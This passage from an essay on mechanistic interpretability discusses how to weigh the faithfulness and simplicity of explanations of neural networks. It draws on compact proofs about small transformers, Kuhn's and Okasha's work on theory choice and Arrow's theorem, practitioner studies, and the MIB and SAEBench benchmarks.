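Gross and colleagues tested the method on small transformers that output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually receives most of the attention.

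They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives averages over all 151 models, with the amount of work rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention calculation | 2²² (about 4 million) | 67.5% |

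"Cubic" means the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, here 64. This proof relies on a mathematical property of one-layer transformers. If the model is right on certain simpler versions of a sequence, it must be right on the sequence itself. For the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, the simpler versions include 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. The verifier therefore only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers.

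The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation. Since the head pays little attention to numbers well below the largest, the verifier can group those numbers together and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them. This saves time, but the assumed case is harder for the model than any real input.

Gross and colleagues' main result is that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the network. They measured understanding by how many free parameters a proof leaves unexplained. This number fell from about 2³⁰ for trying every input to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the sub-cubic ones. They also found that, among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. For example, some proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number, and their bounds tended to be tighter for models where this was closer to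 true. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, how closely a model fit this description accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

This is good evidence that the two measurements capture what they are meant to, at least in a network this simple. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the network.

### Errors that add up, and the state of scaling

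The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation usually approximates several parts of a network and leaves a small error in each. These errors often look like noise and partly cancel in practice, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone can show why. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

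Worst-case error bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Suppose each layer at most doubles any error it receives and adds a new error of up to 0.1. After ten layers, the bound is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102, even if the real error never exceeds 1.

ARC, which funded the study, concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. For the same kind of model, it produced a heuristic explanation that estimates these errors instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but they come with no guarantee.

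Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how to scale compact proofs to much larger models and still get informative bounds. Part of this problem is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) makes some progress on this part by setting out a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features, and the same procedure would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

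The resulting bounds are still vacuous for a whole model, though not within a single MLP layer. One reason is that the proof treats features one at a time, while a neuron responds to all of them together. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total input from features. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing activations. Allowing the reconstruction loss to grow by 20% raised it to 80%. Researchers can therefore train an explanation to be easier to prove things about, at some loss of accuracy.

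Proofs about other kinds of explanation have a similar limit. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) greatly reduces the number of checks needed to find a provably minimal set of input features, but only for networks that add up a separate function of each feature. The verification software these methods use does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

### Choosing from the frontier

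All of these scores still require judgement, but they settle some comparisons. Suppose a third explanation, C, needs 450 bits and leaves 20 bits of corrections per thousand inputs. B is shorter and more accurate, so it scores better than C regardless of the number of inputs counted. The Pareto frontier is the set of explanations that no other explanation beats in this way. A and B are both on it, so choosing between them requires a weighting.

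In the study of maximum-finding networks, for example, the proof with the simplified attention calculation takes more work than the ordinary sub-cubic proof and guarantees lower accuracy, so anyone who cares only about work and accuracy should prefer the ordinary one. The other three proofs in the table are on the frontier, along with the empty proof, which guarantees 0% accuracy.

Choosing among these four requires a penalty for work, and the result depends on the unit in which work is counted. If the score subtracts 10 percentage points of guaranteed accuracy for each million operations, the sub-cubic proof scores highest. If it instead subtracts a fixed amount for each doubling of the work, the sub-cubic proof can never score highest, because any penalty large enough to put it ahead of the cubic proof puts the empty proof, counted as a single operation, ahead of both. A two-part code and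 surprise accounting avoid this problem because both of their terms are in bits, but calculating those bits requires a code or a set of prior expectations.

The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one mathematical trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%, for about the same amount of work. The trick helps when two quantities depend on the same number in the sequence. A proof that takes the worst case of each separately may give that number two different values at once, which no real input could do. Gross and colleagues had the same explanation of the network in both cases, so the drop in the bound reflects a weaker proof, not a less faithful explanation. A loose bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a tight bound from a short proof is good evidence for it.

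Researchers also have to decide what to prove. Gross and colleagues bounded accuracy with every sequence equally likely, so a part of the network that never affects whether the answer is right contributes nothing to the score. In GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Mover heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer, the recipient's name. A verifier could assume the worst-case effect from these heads and still return a good bound on accuracy if the model preferred that name by a wide enough margin. Explaining the size of that margin would require a different theorem, and researchers might then prefer a different explanation.

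Researchers who disagree about the weighting can still agree on where it changes the ranking. Given the same code, they would both find that A beats B below 7,500 inputs and loses above that number. Reporting this is more informative than just naming a winner.

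## Why no algorithm settles the choice

Scientists in other fields also disagree about how to weigh criteria. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists share criteria for a good theory, but that these criteria don't amount to a procedure for choosing one.

### Kuhn's argument

The argument that Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, put forward runs roughly like this:

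1. Scientists share a set of criteria. A theory should be accurate, consistent with itself and with accepted theories in related fields, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in new findings.
2. Each criterion is imprecise, so scientists can reasonably disagree about which theory meets it better.
3. The criteria conflict. For example, the simpler theory may clash with accepted physics.
4. Two scientists can therefore accept the same criteria and the same evidence, choose different theories, and both be free of error.
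5. The criteria work as values, which guide a choice, and not as rules, which would dictate it.

Even accuracy is sometimes an imprecise criterion, as chemists found when they chose between the oxygen theory of burning and the older theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Everyone agreed that the oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of phlogiston had hardly tried to explain. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals are much more alike than their ores. To choose the more accurate theory, chemists first had to decide whether weights or resemblances mattered more. Researchers face the same kind of decision when a circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" over "John" but not the probability it assigns to "Mary".

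Kuhn's example for simplicity is the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy. To explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, such as why they sometimes seem to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. But astronomers spent their time calculating where a planet would be on a given night, which took about as much work in either system.

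The two systems also show how criteria conflict. Accepted physics used a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and why clouds drift slowly, so consistency favoured Ptolemy. Neither system was more accurate until Kepler revised Copernicus's, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. An astronomer in 1600 could defend Ptolemy's system by giving more weight to consistency, or Copernicus's by giving more weight to the number of circles.

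Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that conflict between criteria is a more basic problem than vagueness. Scientists can always make a vague criterion precise by splitting it, for instance by dividing simplicity into "few circles" and "little calculation", but they then have to decide how much each part counts. If researchers did this with every formula for faithfulness and every notion of simplicity, they would have a dozen or more precise criteria and would still need to weight them.

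Critics accused Kuhn of reducing science to mob psychology, which he thought was a complete misunderstanding. He believed that scientists have good reasons for their choices, though not reasons that compel everyone. A historian can call the chemist Joseph Priestley unreasonable for resisting the oxygen theory for so long, but Kuhn thought there was no point at which his resistance became illogical. (The philosopher John Norton objects, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, that the word "values" suggests people are free to choose the criteria.)

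*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* explains that Kuhn saw an advantage in scientists weighing the criteria differently. Some of them will work on each theory, so the field doesn't rely entirely on one that may fail. The paper adds that people with very different weightings will still agree if one theory is better than its rivals on every criterion, and it suggests that Newton's physics had this advantage over Descartes's. The same holds for explanations of networks, so weightings matter only when the Pareto frontier contains more than one explanation.

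### Arrow's theorem

Kuhn thought that there were many acceptable rules for choosing a theory and no neutral way to choose among them. Okasha considers the more troubling possibility that no rule is acceptable. He takes the idea from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 studied how a society could combine its members' rankings of several options into a single ranking. Okasha replaces the people with criteria and the options with theories.

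We can compare three hypothetical circuits for the Mary and John sentences. We measure faithfulness by the share of the score gap a circuit recovers on the original sentences, simplicity by how few heads it has, and scope by how many of seven task variants it works on.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Heads | Variants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60 | 4 |
| Y | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| Z | 80% | 26 | 7 |

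From best to worst, the circuits rank X, Y, Z for faithfulness; Y, Z, X for simplicity; and Z, X, Y for scope. Preferring whichever of two circuits is better on most of the criteria gives circular preferences, with no circuit first, because X is better than Y on faithfulness and scope, Y is better than Z on faithfulness and simplicity, and Z is better than X on simplicity and scope.

If researchers compare the circuits two at a time and keep the winner, the result depends on the order, because the last circuit to be compared always wins. If they start with X and Y, X wins but then loses to Z, whereas if they start with Y and Z, Y wins but then loses to X. Three research teams could each publish a circuit that improves on the previous one on two of the three criteria, and the third team's circuit could be the same one the field started with.

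Arrow's theorem shows that the trouble isn't specific to majorities. In Okasha's version, a rule takes the order of the theories on each criterion and produces an overall order, with ties allowed. It should meet four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever the order on each criterion.
- Weak Pareto: a theory that is better than another on every criterion is better overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on where a third theory comes.
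- Non-dictatorship: no criterion is so powerful that being better on it always means being better overall.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are at least three options. Majority comparison fails because it doesn't always produce an order. Another rule gives each circuit two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. This always produces an order, but it violates independence. X, Y and Z tie on three points each. If Z came last on every criterion, X would have five points and Y would have four, although nothing about X or Y had changed.

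If the theorem applies to science, there is no acceptable rule for choosing between theories, and Kuhn was wrong to think there are many. Okasha regards this as a worse threat to the rationality of science than Kuhn's view, under which scientists who can't agree on a rule might still each be following a good one.

### Ways out for ordinary science and for networks

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two theories, as in all of Kuhn's examples. Okasha replies that scientists often have more options, as climate researchers do when they compare many models. Neural networks are an extreme case, because GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form 2¹⁴⁴ different sets. A published dispute over two circuits therefore leaves out most of the alternatives.

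A more serious objection concerns the condition of unrestricted domain. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, points out that some criteria can rank a given set of theories in only one way. Simplicity is an example, since new data can change which theory fits best but not which is simplest. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties, so two criteria allow more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings. In Morreau's toy model of science, at most 511 of these can occur. It seems absurd to reject a rule because it fails on combinations that could never arise.

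This objection applies well to explanations of networks. X has 60 heads and Y has 10, and no experiment can change which has fewer. Morreau also mentions a restriction on accuracy that does not carry over to circuits. A parabola can always fit data at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is a special case of a parabola. But Wang and colleagues found that a larger circuit can be less faithful than a smaller one.

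In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepts that unrestricted domain is too strong, but notes that versions of Arrow's result also hold under many weaker conditions. When he wrote, nobody had fully worked out the case in which simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark, who showed that some rules do meet Arrow's other three conditions if there are no ties on either criterion. But under these rules, a single criterion decides the order of at least one pair in every set of three theories. One such rule for three circuits always puts the simplest first and orders the other two by faithfulness. Nobody would want to use it, because the simplest circuit would win even if it were completely wrong.

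Morreau shows that the impossibility can return if scientists want to treat every set of rivals in the same way. The simplest theory may be the most accurate in one set and the least accurate in another. Across enough sets, every combination of rankings may occur. Any rule that depends only on those rankings, and not on which theories are being ranked, must then violate weak Pareto or let one criterion dictate. Morreau sees nothing unscientific in weighing simplicity differently in ecology and in physics, so scientists could avoid the problem by using different rules in different fields.

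That solution is less attractive for interpretability, where a benchmark such as MIB is useful because it applies the same measures to many tasks and models. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) makes a similar practical case for a single rule that scientists can use with any theories and criteria. Morreau's objection therefore helps researchers settling one dispute about GPT-2 small more than it helps those designing a leaderboard.

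Other philosophers defend Kuhn by requiring less of a rational choice. In *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* (2017), Marcoci and Nguyen argue that the threat disappears if one takes seriously the subjective elements Kuhn saw in theory choice. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, also avoids Okasha's conclusion with a more nuanced account of what scientific rationality requires. Such replies can show that two researchers are both reasonable when one reads "faithful" as matching the score gap and the other as matching the probabilities, but they don't give the two a shared verdict on the circuit.

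### Using scores instead of rankings

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which contain very little information. The ranking X, Y, Z for faithfulness doesn't show that X is only 5 points ahead of Y while Y is 10 ahead of Z, or whether a lead in faithfulness is large compared with a lead in simplicity. The economist Amartya Sen found that the impossibility can disappear if rules may use scores instead of rankings. But the rule also needs some way to compare scores on different criteria, because knowing the size of the gaps on each one isn't enough.

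Okasha gives the Akaike score from statistics as an example of a rule that does this:

Akaike score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters.

A theory's score is its log-likelihood, which is higher when the fit is better, minus its number of parameters. A straight line has two parameters and a parabola has three. If their log-likelihoods are −10 and −9.4, they score −12 and −12.4, so the line ranks higher even though the parabola fits better. Under this rule, the ranking of two theories depends only on those two, a theory that is better on both fit and simplicity always ranks higher, and neither criterion alone decides every comparison.

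Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objects that scientists seldom have numbers like these. When biologists debated in the 1940s whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had any parameters to count. Some criteria, such as fruitfulness, may only ever allow a ranking, and Stegenga doubts that scientists can compare criteria with different kinds of scale. Okasha largely agrees that the numbers are often missing, but disagrees that the criteria must share a scale. If each criterion has a true zero and no negative values, scientists can compare theories by percentages, such as 10% less scope but 15% more accuracy, and this is enough to escape the theorem.

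Researchers who study neural networks are in a much better position than the biologists were, because they can count attention heads, connections and bits, time a verifier, and measure the score gap after an ablation. They can therefore score explanations on faithfulness and simplicity instead of only ranking them, which avoids Arrow's theorem, so the theorem is not what prevents them from agreeing on these two criteria. Stegenga's objection still applies to fruitfulness and intelligibility, which researchers can rarely measure in a way that others would accept.

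Once researchers can use scores, however, a great many rules meet the conditions, and the conditions don't favour any of them. This supports Kuhn's conclusion that no single algorithm settles the choice. Scores on different criteria are easy to compare in Okasha's technical sense, where "X is more faithful than Y is simple" is meaningful as long as nobody is free to rescale either number. But that doesn't establish how much extra faithfulness would justify including one more attention head in an explanation. Statisticians have arguments for the Akaike score's rate of one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, but these concern theories fitted to noisy data and don't supply a rate for attention heads.

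Researchers who can't measure how well a theory meets a criterion could grade it instead. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes avoiding the impossibility this way. In Boyer-Kassem's version, scientists grade each theory from "excellent" to "poor" on every criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi already rate interpretability methods in a similar way, as good, moderate or poor. With grades, infinitely many rules meet a set of conditions similar to Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem narrows these down to one by adding a condition that limits how much a mistaken grade can affect the result. That rule, Majority Judgment, compares the theories' median grades and breaks ties using the surrounding grades.

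The astronomy example shows what the rule leaves open. Boyer-Kassem imagines these grades from an astronomer around 1600:

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very good |

Both theories have a middle grade of "good". Ptolemy wins the tie-break because his other two grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. So even when everyone accepts the rule and the grades, the result depends on how the astronomer weights the criteria. The method also assumes that "good" means the same for simplicity as for accuracy. A researcher who grades a circuit's size of 26 heads and its faithfulness of 87% both as "good" has already judged how the two compare.

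Scorzato is more optimistic than Kuhn. He argues that accuracy, combined with his restricted measure of complexity, can supply a general rule for choosing between theories. He would test such a rule by checking whether it reproduces the choices that scientists broadly agree on. That test would be hard to run in interpretability, where there are few agreed choices.

### Three simple rules

A weighted sum is the most familiar way to combine scores. The table scores each of the three circuits by taking its faithfulness in percentage points, subtracting an amount for each head and adding an amount for each variant covered.

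| Cost per head | Bonus per variant | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 93 | 90 | 84.4 | X |
| 0.3 | 1 | 81 | 88 | 79.2 | Y |
| 0.1 | 5 | 109 | 94 | 112.4 | Z |

Each row gives a clear order, so the circle is gone, but any of the three circuits can come first. To use a weighted sum, researchers must assume that the criteria trade off at the same rate everywhere. Each head lowers the score by the same amount in a circuit of 10 as in a circuit of 60, and raising faithfulness from 20% to 21% adds as much as raising it from 94% to 95%. They must also accept that enough simplicity can make up for any lack of faithfulness. If each head subtracts 10 points and each variant adds 1, all three circuits score below zero, and an empty circuit, which explains nothing, comes first.

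Multiplying scores avoids some of these problems. If the score is faithfulness divided by the number of heads, an empty explanation no longer automatically ranks first, as long as researchers exclude circuits with no heads. Counting in different units, such as pairs of heads, doesn't change the order. Okasha has this kind of percentage comparison in mind. But researchers could just as well raise faithfulness to some power before dividing. With a power of 1, Y scores much higher than X, because X is only about 6% more faithful and has six times as many heads. With a power of 40, X scores higher. The power acts as a weight and is no easier to justify.

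Another rule is to set a minimum level of faithfulness and choose the simplest explanation that reaches it. Ayonrinde and colleagues chose between sparse autoencoders in this way, and such a rule would also select Hadad and colleagues' cardinally minimal circuits. Researchers using this rule don't have to decide how many percentage points of faithfulness they would give up to remove one attention head. The rule also excludes any explanation that falls below the minimum, however simple it is.

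Choosing the smallest circuit that meets a minimum faithfulness requires a defensible minimum. With a minimum of 90%, researchers would choose Y, which has 10 heads. If another sample of sentences put Y at 89.9%, they would choose X, which has 60, because of a difference too small to matter. They must also assume that faithfulness above the minimum has no further value, so they would choose Y over a circuit with 11 heads and 99% faithfulness. And they have to fix the measure along with the minimum, since a circuit's score depends heavily on how they test it.

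The best justification for a minimum level of faithfulness is the purpose the explanation will serve. If an engineer wants to use a circuit to predict when a model will fail, and can tolerate missing one failure in a hundred, that tolerance determines the minimum. Setting a minimum works well in such cases because someone has already decided how much faithfulness is enough. A researcher who only wants to understand GPT-2 small has no comparable reason to choose 90% over 85%.

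Under strict priority for faithfulness, researchers choose the most faithful explanation and use simplicity only to break ties, so they need neither a rate nor a minimum. Okasha considers the equivalent rule for science, which always puts fit with the data first. Some empiricists would welcome it, and the philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that accuracy is an end in itself while the other criteria matter only as signs of it. The rule violates Arrow's condition of non-dictatorship but meets the other three, even if researchers can only rank explanations on each criterion.

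Okasha objects that if there are more than two criteria, scientists still have to decide whether simplicity or scope should break ties first. More importantly, he argues, scientific data contain errors, so the theory that fits best may be fitting the errors and may do worse on new data.

This objection about errors applies differently to networks. GPT-2 small always gives the same scores for the same text, so its outputs have no measurement error of the usual kind. But a close match on only a sample of inputs can still be misleading, as it was for some of Friedman and colleagues' simplified models.

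Giving faithfulness strict priority over simplicity has a more basic problem for networks. Unlike physicists, who have no perfect theory, researchers studying a network always have a perfectly faithful account of it, the network itself. A full list of GPT-2 small's weights and the operations that use them would be more faithful than X, Y and Z, so simplicity would matter only if a shorter explanation matched the list exactly. Researchers who adopt this rule must either assume that such an explanation exists or exclude the full network from the candidates, and excluding it already gives simplicity some weight.

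Researchers who put faithfulness first and use simplicity only to break ties might soften this rule by treating small differences in faithfulness as ties. Suppose that differences of up to 5 points count as ties, and that there are three circuits: one with 95% faithfulness and 60 heads, one with 91% and 30 heads, and one with 87% and 10 heads. The 30-head circuit ties with the 60-head circuit on faithfulness and is simpler, so it ranks above it. The 10-head circuit ranks above the 30-head circuit for the same reason. But the 60-head circuit ranks above the 10-head circuit because it is 8 points more faithful, so the rankings form a cycle. Fixed bands, such as 80–89% and 90–99%, would prevent this, but they would treat 90% and 99% as equal while giving 90% absolute priority over 89%.

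## How researchers weigh the criteria in practice

Without an agreed rule, people who explain neural networks use their own judgement when explanations conflict. Few studies have examined how they choose, and the most direct evidence comes from people who use feature attributions at work.

### What practitioners do when explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into conflicting results. They considered results conflicting when the methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.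 A difference in importance values alone wasn't enough, since 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods aren't directly comparable.

Such conflicts are easy to produce. Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to a network that sorts news articles by topic and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of those words.

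They then ran an online study with 25 people, including 13 graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 data scientists or engineers from three companies. The network used seven facts about a defendant to predict the rating they would get from COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, drawn as bar charts, and said whether the two in each pair agreed and which one they would rely on. About a third of the time, they preferred a method for its general merits, such as a sounder theory or a more recent paper. Almost as often, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, they said that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

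Only the appeal to intuition depends on the explanation's content, and it is a judgement of plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg reject as a test of faithfulness. But the participants had little other information to use, because the bar charts came without faithfulness scores.

Krishna and colleagues asked participants how they handle such conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who had met them, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two would measure something like fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% is the 12 people in the first two groups. With only 14 answers, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 60% to 96%, even if we treat them as a random sample. Krishna and colleagues call the rules of thumb arbitrary, which seems fair for those based on how recent a method is or how well its software is documented. But some people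 favoured methods that were easy to understand or had a solid theory behind them, which are defensible reasons.

These results carry over only partly to interpretability researchers. The participants chose between ready-made attributions, whereas someone who proposes a circuit can ablate parts of the network and measure the effect. The study included academics, but it doesn't report whether any worked on circuits or sparse autoencoders. It does show that people can have several explanation methods and still lack a principled way to choose between their results.

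Later work has tried to make the choice unnecessary. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to be accurate and also to get similar attributions from two gradient-based methods. On housing data, agreement between those two methods about which of two features matters more rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and another method, neither used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy, so whoever trains one has to decide how much accuracy to give up for agreement. This training doesn't help explain a network that already exists, and two methods can agree and both be wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable.

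### How scientists rank theoretical virtues

Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers about the criteria they value in a theory, and found that all three groups ranked them in very similar orders. Schindler concludes that theory choice is much more determinate than some philosophers have suggested.

The groups differed more over whether simplicity is a reason to believe a theory or only makes it convenient. Social scientists in particular saw it as a reason for belief, but philosophers did not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, so they are closer to the social scientists. According to the preprint of Schindler's survey, all three groups regarded unification as a reason for belief and considered it separate from simplicity.

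All three groups also preferred syntactic parsimony (few and concise principles) to ontological parsimony (assuming few entities or kinds of entity). If interpretability researchers share this preference, they should care more about how briefly they can state a circuit's algorithm than about how many heads the circuit has. But they usually report the number of heads or connections, perhaps because it is easier to calculate.

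Researchers who rank the criteria in the same order can still choose different explanations. Suppose one explanation scores 95 for faithfulness and 40 for simplicity, and another scores 80 and 90. Two researchers both consider faithfulness more important. If one gives it 90% of the weight, the totals are 89.5 and 81, so that researcher prefers the more faithful explanation. If the other gives it 60%, the totals are 73 and 84, so that researcher prefers the simpler one. The survey makes the disagreements Kuhn described look less drastic, but it doesn't show how much weight scientists give each criterion. It also records what scientists say they value, which may differ from how they choose.

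There seems to be no published survey of how interpretability researchers weigh faithfulness, simplicity and the other criteria, so their weightings have to be inferred from what they publish, most easily from benchmarks.

### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark rewards

A benchmark scores every entry by the same rule, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a claim about what a field should consider important. Their benchmark, MIB, compares methods for finding circuits, rather than individual circuits, on four tasks, including the Mary and John task. Each method either ranks a model's connections or supplies circuits at a range of sizes. Its score is an area calculated from the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes.

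Because the score is an area, a size counts for more when it is far from its neighbours on the scale. The trapezoidal rule that MIB uses gives these weights:

| Share of the model's connections in the circuit | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% together | 1.4% |
| 2% and 5% together | 6% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% (the full model) | 25% |

Methods score higher on MIB if they find faithful circuits at small sizes, but the circuits small enough for a person to study add little to the total score. Suppose method A recovers 75% of the behaviour at every circuit size up to 50%, while method B recovers nothing at sizes up to 10% and everything from 20% onwards.

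| Scoring rule | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit performance ratio (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.85 | B |
| Circuit–model distance (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.15 | B |
| Plain average over the ten sizes | 0.78 | 0.30 | A |
| Faithfulness at 5% of connections | 0.75 | 0 | A |

Researchers also use the rule in the last row. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports faithfulness at 5% of connections in its main tables and shows other sizes separately. A researcher who wants to read the circuit would choose A, while one who wants to know which half of a model can be removed safely would choose B.

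MIB's own two scores can also favour different methods. On multiple-choice questions in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a method that ranks individual neurons had the best performance ratio, at 1.87, which makes it preferable for finding the parts that help the model answer correctly. A method that ranks connections had a performance ratio of only 1.00, but its distance was 0.09, compared with 0.33 for the neuron method, so it is preferable for reproducing the model's behaviour. The benchmark also builds the circuits differently for each score, using the components with the most positive effects for the performance ratio and those with the largest effects of either sign for the distance.

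How simple a circuit looks also depends on the unit used to measure its size. MIB counts a whole component as all of its outgoing connections. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably why circuits made of whole components do poorly, since they can't be as sparse as circuits made of individual connections. Those circuits would look much simpler if researchers counted components instead, as Wang and colleagues did when they reported 26 heads.

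Finally, researchers have to combine the results for different tasks and models. MIB's leaderboard shows both a plain average and an average taken after converting each result to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which makes an outstanding result on one task add less. For example, if one method has performance ratios of 3.2 and 0.3 on two tasks and another has 1.6 on both, the first has the higher plain average, by 1.75 to 1.6, but the second is ahead after the conversion, by 0.83 to 0.77.

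A competition can spread these choices through a field. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes one that used MIB, where filtering out components with unstable contributions was particularly effective. Neither MIB score measures whether anyone can understand the resulting circuit, so entrants had no incentive to make it easier to understand.

### What SAEBench rewards

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, leaves more of the weighting to its users. It compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on eight measures.

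| Measure | What an autoencoder has to do to score well |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstruct activations well enough for the model to go on predicting text |
| Automated interpretability | Have features that a language model can describe and then recognise in new texts |
| Sparse probing | Have a single feature that picks out a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Keep a general feature active on all its cases, without narrower features taking some over |
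| RAVEL | Allow one fact to change without affecting others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Allow the removal of some biology knowledge without harming other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Isolate an unwanted concept, such as gender, in a few features |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Keep the features for different classes apart, so that removing one class's features leaves the others intact |

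Researchers had usually compared autoencoders by the loss recovered at a given number of active features. By that standard, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, were slightly worse than other types. But they got the best results on five of eight measures: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. A researcher might reject them for replacing activations with an accurate reconstruction, but would probably choose them for switching off a single concept.

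Matryoshka autoencoders win on five of the eight measures. But counting measures gives separation more weight than reconstruction, since four of the eight test whether an autoencoder separates concepts and only one tests reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues sort the measures into four abilities: detecting concepts, being interpretable, reconstructing activations and separating concepts. Matryoshka autoencoders do best in two of these, detection and separation, so a count by ability would be much closer. Okasha's point about simplicity applies here, because splitting a criterion into several measures can give it more weight.

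The choice of benchmark also determines which methods are compared. SAEBench mainly ranks sparse autoencoders against each other. MIB's second leaderboard compares them with other methods, by testing whether the features each method finds correspond to a variable in an algorithm that researchers have already proposed. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method trained to find the proposed variable did best. This test suits researchers who have a hypothesis, but it doesn't measure whether a method can find concepts that nobody had thought of, which is one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder.

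### Judging without a score

Researchers also compare different kinds of evidence without adding them up. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, the models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers searched for circuits separately on rare and common tokens. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, which suggested that the models handled rare and common tokens differently.

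Two other kinds of evidence counted against separate mechanisms. Connections found for one group of tokens also helped with the others, and a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Interchange interventions indicated that the models' internal representations were interchangeable between rare and common tokens. The researchers concluded that they had no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms. They gave the differences in structure less weight partly because repeated searches on the same group of tokens also produced different circuits.

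Tests that find no difference may be too weak to detect one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. This makes the original conclusion much more convincing, although the tests could still have missed an accuracy advantage of about one percentage point.

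Comparing an explanation with a random baseline takes less work. The saliency maps that looked just as convincing for a network with random weights failed a check of this kind. MIB includes a similar check for circuits, which gives every connection a random importance and scores the resulting circuits. For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a distance of 0.75, the same as circuits that recover nothing until they include the whole model. One published method selects connections by how closely one component's output resembles the next one's input, without intervening on the network. It beat random circuits in most of the 11 combinations of task and model, but did worse in three. On the Mary and John task in Llama 3.1, for example, its distance was 0.83, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. In those three cases, the resemblance between components was a poor guide to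 what the behaviour depended on.

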